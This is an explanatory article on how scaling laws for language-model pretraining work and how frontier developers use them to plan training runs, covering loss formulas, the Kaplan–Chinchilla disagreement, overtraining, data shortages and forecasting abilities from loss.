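# How scaling laws shape the strategy of frontier AI developers

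## What scaling laws are

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the model's size, the amount of data it trains on and the computing power used in training. The relation is unusually regular for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each time developers multiply the computing power by ten and divide it sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the error drops by roughly the same percentage.

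Such a formula is most useful to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, are some months behind. Microsoft and Meta also train large models. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the computing for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google's laboratory DeepMind, notes that developers can typically train a model of the largest size only once. A formula fitted on cheap small models lets them estimate the result before they commit the money.

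### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and words in the web text it used for measurements averaged 1.4 tokens each. Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.

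Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of making such a model. The training program runs the model over a stretch of text, compares its predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over trillions of tokens. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

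The loss measures how well the model predicts. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm and drop the minus sign. The average over all tokens is the loss, and lower is better. Consider the sentence "The river froze last night." and suppose, for simplicity, that each word and the full stop is one token. A model that has seen "The" has five predictions to make. With invented probabilities, the sum runs like this:

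| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| river | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| froze | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| last | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 10.127, so the loss on this sentence is 10.127 / 5, or about 2.03. Suppose a better model has learned more about rivers and winter, and doubles the probabilities of "froze" and "last" to 0.10 and 0.20. Each doubling subtracts 0.693 from the sum, whatever the starting probability, so the loss falls to about 1.75. Neither model can predict "river" with much confidence, because thousands of words could reasonably follow the single word "The", and no amount of training will reveal which one the writer chose.

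Many researchers report perplexity instead, which is the same quantity on another scale. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, as the formulas in Chang's university lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, show. The first model above has a perplexity of about 7.6, which means that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.6 equally likely tokens. The second has a perplexity of about 5.7.

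A loss figure is meaningful only in relation to the text it was measured on. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal losses in an essay, quoted at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The test text is OpenAI's own program code, which the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, The Rupture Brief, 2026). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the latest GPT-6 models are below 0.8 (*OpenAI又想叫暂停*, 苏, 2026). These losses are far lower than the 2.03 for the river sentence mainly because code is more repetitive than prose. On 4 December Anthropic published a loss curve measured on its own code, and its cofounder Jared Kaplan cautioned that the two companies' scales are not comparable. Even on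 identical text, the loss per token changes with how a developer splits the text into tokens. Some therefore use loss per byte, which removes that difference, though the result still depends on the text.

### Training compute and the general formula

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions and multiplications. A short rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

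C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain where the six comes from. To pass one token through the network, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

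GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times as much. The approximation leaves out some work, notably part of the computation needed to handle long passages, but this hardly matters for ordinary models. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1% below the rule to 10% above it. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N must count only the parameters used. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time, so each training token takes about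 a thirtieth of the compute that the rule would give for all trillion.

Developers now use compute for reinforcement learning and inference as well as pretraining. Reinforcement learning is a later training stage in which the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. At inference, when people use the finished model, developers use more compute by letting it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Both have their own scaling trends, which the formulas below do not cover.

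For the pretraining loss, most researchers now use the form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation. It corresponds to the entropy of the text, or its inherent unpredictability. The uncertainty about the word "river" in the example above contributes a small part of it. Scaling cannot reduce E. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, because the model is trained on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B determine how large they are to begin with.

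Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from more than 400 training runs, on models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the formula then gives

1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes a hundred times the compute, it gives

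1.69 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 1.91.

The total has fallen by only a tenth, but the part above E, the only part a developer can reduce, has halved from 0.44 to 0.22.

### How researchers found the laws

Before large language models existed, researchers had found that error can fall predictably as training data grows. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, traces this finding to 2001, when Michele Banko and Eric Brill studied programs that choose between easily confused words. The average error fell as a power law of the amount of training data, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. In 2016, a speech-recognition team under Dario Amodei saw the same pattern in the rate of misheard words.

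Each of these covered a single application. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) was the first broad measurement, and it found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Mathematical theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were smaller, so progress needed more data than theory had suggested. A better network design lowered the curve without changing its slope. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) then predicted error from model size and data size together.

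In the same year, the computer scientist Rich Sutton published the best-known statement of the general idea. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human expertise, "and by a large margin". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding into their programs. This helped for a while but then held them back, and methods that used search or learning on a massive scale overtook theirs. The lesson is bitter because it devalues the expertise that researchers are proudest of. The essay contains no formula, though, so a company could not have used it to predict how much ten times the compute would improve a system.

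Kaplan and colleagues supplied the formula ten months later, in work done largely at OpenAI. They trained a long series of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss followed a power law in each quantity, as long as the other two were plentiful enough not to hold the model back:

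- in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076;
- in the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095;
- in compute, spent as efficiently as possible, with an exponent of 0.050.

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute by a little over 3%. The constants have changed since 2020, but the effect is still roughly the same size. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the gain from doubling size or data as a few percent.

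The team also found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. When they tested their models on books or encyclopaedia articles instead of web pages, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with the loss on web pages. The type of network did make a difference. An older design, the LSTM, kept up with transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. For anyone with money to spend, the practical lesson was that scale mattered far more than the details of a transformer's shape. Several members of the team, including Kaplan and Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

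### Reliable progress or diminishing returns

With the compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A hundred times the compute lowers it by about 21%, and a thousand times by about 29%. Halving the loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models has recently grown roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years.

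On ordinary axes this relation is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. On logarithmic axes, where each step along the scale multiplies the quantity by ten, it becomes a straight line that slopes gently downward. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law shows why:

log L = constant − 0.05 × log C

Optimists and sceptics interpret this line differently. Optimists emphasise that it is straight. Kaplan and colleagues saw it hold over eight orders of magnitude in compute with no sign of levelling off at the top, so to optimists it seems reasonable to expect it to hold for another tenfold increase. In 2023 the AI researcher Sam Bowman called this predictability "a powerful tool for driving investment", because a team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will succeed (quoted in Willison, 2023).

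Power laws with small exponents mean diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues noted. For example, if the loss is 3.0 with one unit of compute, adding 9 units lowers it by 0.33, adding another 90 lowers it by 0.29, and adding another 900 lowers it by 0.26. These steps look equally long on a chart with logarithmic axes, but each additional unit of compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth as much as it did one step earlier.

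Both descriptions are correct, and choosing between them depends on what a lower loss is worth, which the line doesn't show. Ten times the compute may be worth the price if an 11% reduction separates a model that can write a working program from one that can't, but not if users barely notice the difference. The choice also depends on how much of the loss one counts. The millionfold figure refers to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, that part, E, is 1.69, so a model that starts at a loss of 2.13 can never halve it, but a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part above E. I would put more weight on the part above E, since E is a property of the text and remains however good the model is.

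### Beyond the measured range

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues compared theirs to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. The comparison is a little generous, since physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules and know roughly where it stops working. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their formulas, which makes it hard to tell when to trust them. This uncertainty affects every record-sized training run, since such a run is by definition outside the range anyone has measured.

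Kaplan and colleagues identified a point where their own equations had to fail. They recommended spending most new compute on larger models and only a little on more data. If developers kept doing this, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows for so little text. The two laws conflict at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a little under 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The largest training runs have since used more than a hundred times that much compute, but they did not follow the 2020 recommendation. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that it gave models far too little data, and developers changed their approach.

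That correction shows how extrapolating from small models can mislead. Many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used larger ones and noticed that the supposedly straight line bends slightly, so that fitting the smallest third of their models led to different conclusions from fitting the largest third. Their own formula has the same weakness. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer's *(Mis)Fitting* survey also found that studies differ in the equation they fit, how they train their models and how they do the fitting, and that any of these can change the resulting law.

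Recent results from the company Magic show how hard it is to recognise a bend. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports losses of 0.552, 0.487, 0.431 and 0.406 bits per byte for four runs whose labels, e21 to e24, suggest tenfold steps in compute. The loss falls by 12%, then 11%, then 6%. It may be slowing because it is approaching the irreducible loss E, or because the last run was somewhat smaller than its label or slightly badly tuned, and four points are too few to tell. In the same chart, Magic's training method matches several well-known open models with between a sixteenth and a twenty-ninth of the compute. A law fitted to one method therefore cannot predict how far a better method will shift the whole curve.

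Theorists are still trying to explain why the power laws appear. A rough argument by Hoffmann and colleagues, based on known results for simpler systems, suggests exponents near 0.5, well above the 0.34 and 0.28 that they measured. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which arises because a model has to represent many more features of language than its layers have dimensions. In this account, the interference shrinks in inverse proportion to layer width.

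## How a developer plans a large training run

A developer starts with a compute budget. It knows roughly how many chips it can use and for how many weeks, and it multiplies these by the speed of each chip to get the training compute, C. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood explains that scaling laws then give the best number of parameters and amount of training text for C.

### Small runs and the forecast

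The developer first trains small models at a series of compute budgets, each several times larger than the last. In the most common design, called IsoFLOP, the developer trains models of different sizes at each budget, with the smaller models training on more text and the larger ones on less. Plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest train on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine such budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

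Marin, an open research project, has published its entire ladder of models, called Delphi. One of them, described in marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens. About one token per parameter is a poor split, but the team needs some runs with too many parameters and too few tokens to find the split that gives the lowest loss.

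Every run also needs a suitable learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, and a suitable batch size, which is the number of tokens processed per step. If these settings suit large models better than small ones, or the reverse, the fitted curve has the wrong slope.

Next comes the fit. The developer fits a parabola to each valley, reads off the best model size for that budget, and draws a straight line through these sizes on logarithmic axes. Extending the line gives the best size for the full run. A second curve, through the lowest loss in each valley, forecasts the loss:

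L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss. Developers use the same method to choose between training recipes, such as two network designs or two mixtures of text. They have to compare the losses the curves predict at the full budget, because the recipe that does better at small scale may improve more slowly as compute grows.

The developer then decides whether to commit to the run. Besides forecasting the loss, the team has to judge what a model with that loss will be able to do, and whether a few more months of research would produce a better model for the same money.

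Once the run is under way, engineers check its loss against the forecast. A loss well above the forecast may be a sign of faulty hardware, a bad batch of text or a poorly chosen learning rate, and engineers can stop the run and restart it from a saved copy. But a healthy run can also look worse than the forecast until near its end, because developers usually lower the learning rate gradually and much of the improvement comes late. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a long run, partway through, has a higher loss than a shorter run that has finished on the same number of tokens.

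The best-known forecast of this kind is for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula above to models trained in the same way as GPT-4, using at most about a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code was very close to the forecast. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on some programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI said predictability mattered because extensive tuning isn't feasible for a run this large. The report doesn't disclose GPT-4's size or compute. OpenAI published the forecast only after it had succeeded, so outsiders can't verify when it was made.

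Marin's forecast is easier to check. The team registered it before the largest Delphi run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens using about 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was based on models trained with at most 1/300 of that compute, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss. Small percentage errors matter more than they seem to because so much of the loss is irreducible. On the Chinchilla curve described below, at around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 15%, and a 2% error to misjudging it by a factor of five.

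### Splitting the budget between size and data

The best split follows from the loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and the budget, C = 6ND. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so every extra parameter leaves less compute for text. Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model slightly larger would reduce the size term by as much as training on less text would increase the data term. Solving for N shows that the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute and their ratio stays the same at every scale.

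Hoffmann and colleagues put that ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the budget becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120).

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this gives about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. They raised model sizes from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 530 billion in Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, but still trained on about 300 billion tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues contradicted the advice, recommending that a developer with ten times the compute increase both model size and training text by a factor of about 3.2.

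Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 62 they tried. It also needed only a quarter as much compute to run. Comparing two models can't establish the exact ratio of tokens to parameters, but it left little doubt that Gopher was far too big for its compute budget.

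### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down, which made them look worse than they should have. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced the 2020 method with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected one feature at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

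| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The 2020 study's exponent was 0.88 before it adjusted for batch size and 0.73 after. The last layer turns the network's internal result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% in the larger models, but by about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up is the opening period of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study, it lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, so the small models needed extra text just to get through it. Both mistakes distorted the results for small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

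*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion. Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, out of its parameter counts, and these make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left out the same parameters over the same range of sizes, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They regard this omission as the main cause of the discrepancy, whereas Porian and colleagues attribute it to three causes. Either way, the error came from how the 2020 team counted the parameters of its small models and trained them.

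No one would have spotted the error from the fit itself. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the wrong line had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, slightly higher than the corrected line's 0.997.

The Chinchilla study contained a fitting error too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The five constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although two of the paper's three methods supported 20 and the team had trained Chinchilla at 20. The fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs where it should have added them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit, as one of the paper's lead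 authors confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made matters worse. The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it gives a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods. The early stop had also produced an absurdly narrow confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required some 600,000 training runs. A later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), found an interval more than forty times wider and confirmed an exponent of about 0.5.

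### What a fitting error costs

The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the 2020 mistake wasted. A well-balanced model could have reached GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of the compute, Gopher's with half, and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third. The waste increased with the budget because the two rules diverge further as compute grows. Pearce and Song write that "vast amounts of compute" were used inefficiently.

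These developers could have made this mistake without being careless, because they relied on the same published law, it fitted its data almost perfectly, and a convincing test required a second model on Gopher's scale. One mistake in a shared formula could therefore misdirect a whole industry's spending for two years. A developer with its own ladder of smaller training runs is less exposed to this, as long as it varies the ratio of text to parameters and doesn't only increase both together.

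*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined smaller errors that persist in the parabola method, which Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have used. The curves of loss against model size are not true parabolas, and the estimate drifts further if the models trained at a given compute budget are not centred on the best size. With the published data for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, the method overstates the best number of tokens by about 60%. That error wastes only 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the wasted compute is worth about $1.4 million. Loss changes little near the best size, so a developer has to miss it by a wide margin to waste much compute.

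A wide miss may still be possible at the frontier. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula goes wrong when a model has very little or very much text for its size. The formula adds a size term to a data term, as if extra text were worth the same to a small model as to a large one. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the separate terms predict. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power:

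L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting k vary cut the error in predicting the largest runs in the paper's own data from 5.2% to 0.7%. At frontier budgets, the best ratios under the two formulas differ by a factor of 100. The new formula fits the measured ratios better, but those all come from runs that used less than 10^23 FLOP, so neither formula has much support at 10^26 FLOP.

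### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

Twenty training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if training compute is all that matters. Serving the finished model also takes compute, about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A smaller model uses less compute per token, and training it on more text can make up for its size.

Suppose a developer wants the loss that the corrected formula predicts for Chinchilla, about 1.97, and expects to serve 20 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. Three models would reach this loss (compute in units of 10^24 FLOP):

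| Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.59 | 2.80 | 3.39 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.77 | 1.40 | 2.17 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 1.95 | 0.80 | 2.75 |

Halving the model's size raises the training cost by 30% but cuts the total cost of training and serving by more than a third. The savings from serving the smaller model cover its extra training cost after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Shrinking it further to 20 billion parameters is a mistake at this serving volume, because the amount of training text it needs grows faster than the savings.

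Developers call this overtraining, although the term does not mean the model is defective. The 20-billion-parameter model in the table would train on about 800 tokens per parameter, where Videau and colleagues found the Chinchilla formula least reliable, so its row is the least certain. A developer can still forecast such runs if its ladder includes overtrained models. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a model trained on 32 times the compute-optimal amount of text.

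How far a developer trains a model past the compute-optimal point depends on how much people will use it. Czech and colleagues report that developers deliberately overtrain small and medium models, while the largest model in a family often stays near that point. A long training run can pay for itself many times over if the model is cheap to run and answers most of a company's traffic, but it may not for a flagship with fewer users.

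### When text runs short

All of these plans need a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token may need even more. In his forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov estimates that the best ratio for these models is 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter. At 120, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 45 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter.

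Nesov assumes that a developer can gather about 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. On that assumption, the largest runs of 2026 still have enough data, but those of 2027 would need 1.75 times the supply and those of 2031 would need 15 times. The supply figure and the ratios are both uncertain, and changing either would move the date when data runs short by a year or more.

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text again. The Chinchilla formula can't show what this is worth, because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, it counts a repeated token as equal to a new one. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a common correction, in which each further pass over the text adds less than the one before. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the text is worth

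U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

fresh tokens, where R\* is a constant that researchers fit to training runs. If R\* were 15, four extra passes would be worth about 3.5 passes of new text, but forty would be worth only 14. The first few repeats are therefore a bargain for a developer with compute to spare.

Under this formula, the gains from repeating text level off but never reverse. In real training, a model that sees the same passages too often begins to memorise them, and its loss on new text rises again. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews newer laws that capture this U-shaped curve, as well as early experiments in which repeating even a small part of the text made models worse. Researchers are now looking for stronger regularisation (changes to training that discourage memorising) so that developers can repeat the text more times before the loss rises.

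A shortage of text also changes the best way to split compute between model size and training data. The developer can no longer add new tokens in step with model size, so it has to choose between more passes over the same text and a larger model. Nesov divides the shortfall equally between the two, a rule he says recent research only vaguely supports. He estimates that a 2031 model would train on its text about four times and have four times as many parameters as it would with unlimited data. It would also cost about four times as much to serve, which counteracts the savings from overtraining.

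The other remedy is to use a language model to write synthetic data, either from scratch or by rephrasing existing web pages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) surveys experiments that used rephrased pages as an alternative to repetition, and others in which good text in one language partly replaced missing text in another. The paper's own scaling law covers a case that many developers face, where general web text is plentiful but one valuable kind of text is scarce. The planner must then choose both how often to repeat the scarce text and how large to make the model.

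## What lower loss says about what a model can do

A loss forecast gives a developer a good idea of how well its next model will predict text, but customers and safety staff want to know whether the model will be able to do tasks such as repairing a large program or breaking into a company's network. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how far such abilities can be predicted from loss.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

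In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose sharply above that level. If this pattern were general, a developer could forecast the loss to within a fraction of a percent and still be surprised by what the finished model can do.

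A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets the point only if all ten are right. If it gives each correct token a probability p, it answers correctly with probability p^10:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
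| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

The left column could come from models that improve steadily, yet a chart of the right column looks flat and then steep. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they counted wrong tokens instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly.

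All-or-nothing scoring often measures what people care about, because a program that is nine-tenths right is of little use to someone who needs it to work. But a developer can predict that models will gain the ability being tested, long before they score above zero, by tracking the probability that small models assign to the correct answer.

In 2024 researchers at Tsinghua University plotted scores on 12 datasets against loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. On some tasks, though, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold that was the same for all of those tasks. The threshold remained when the team used smoother scoring, so Schaeffer's explanation does not cover every case. The threshold is of limited use to a planner, because the team could locate it only with models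 that had already crossed it.

### Forecasting scores from compute

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps, first predicting the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss. Researchers who tried this on 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, could predict the error rate averaged over a set of tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. But errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score and may grow. In the ten-token example, an error of 0.02 in the loss per token adds up over the ten tokens and changes the predicted accuracy by about a fifth.

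In December 2025 a team at Apple left out the middle step and fitted accuracy directly to training compute. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, they found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. In an invented example, one model scores 30% and another with ten times the compute scores 45%. The left side, −log(Q), falls by about a third, from 1.20 to 0.80. If each further tenfold increase in compute lowers it by the same proportion, the next two models score 59% and 70%. The formula also fits Schaeffer's account. For a ten-token answer, −log(p^10) is ten times the loss on each token, so if that loss falls as a power law, −log(p^10) does too.

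The Apple team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, using two mixtures of text. The direct fit predicted the performance of larger models better than the two-step method did, and the team extended the direct fit to cover other ratios of tokens to parameters and several attempts at each question. Training their largest model on all 350 billion tokens would have taken only about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/2,800 of a frontier run of 10^26. The formula also lets accuracy approach 100%, which no model can reach on a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key.

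A bigger limitation is that the small models must already score above zero. Allowing repeated attempts helps, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will almost certainly fail on a single try but has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand. In experiments on problems with free-form answers, raising the number of attempts from 1 to 100 increased the exponent that links success to training compute from about 0.12 to 0.33, which made the benefit of scale much easier to see. For its 2023 forecast of GPT-4's programming results, OpenAI had used nearly the same formula as Apple's, which averages the logarithm of the success rate over problems. Its report still listed other abilities as hard to predict.

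### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until late 2026, outsiders could compare loss with ability only in small models or open ones. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on the same held-out code. Base models have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues for this measure on the grounds that a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that the many techniques developers apply to the model mostly harness that intelligence. Compression and prediction are mathematically the same problem. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.1.

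Matching the losses to particular models shows that the differences are larger than they look. The losses below come from the essay, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column gives the probability that each model typically assigned to the correct next token (the geometric mean, e^−loss).

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Pachocki's description |
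|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | where further transformative abilities should appear |

The last row is a forecast of abilities from loss, and no fitted curve supports it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. Pachocki can say where the mathematics appeared because OpenAI has already trained that model. The only support for the next row down is that each large drop in loss so far has brought something new.

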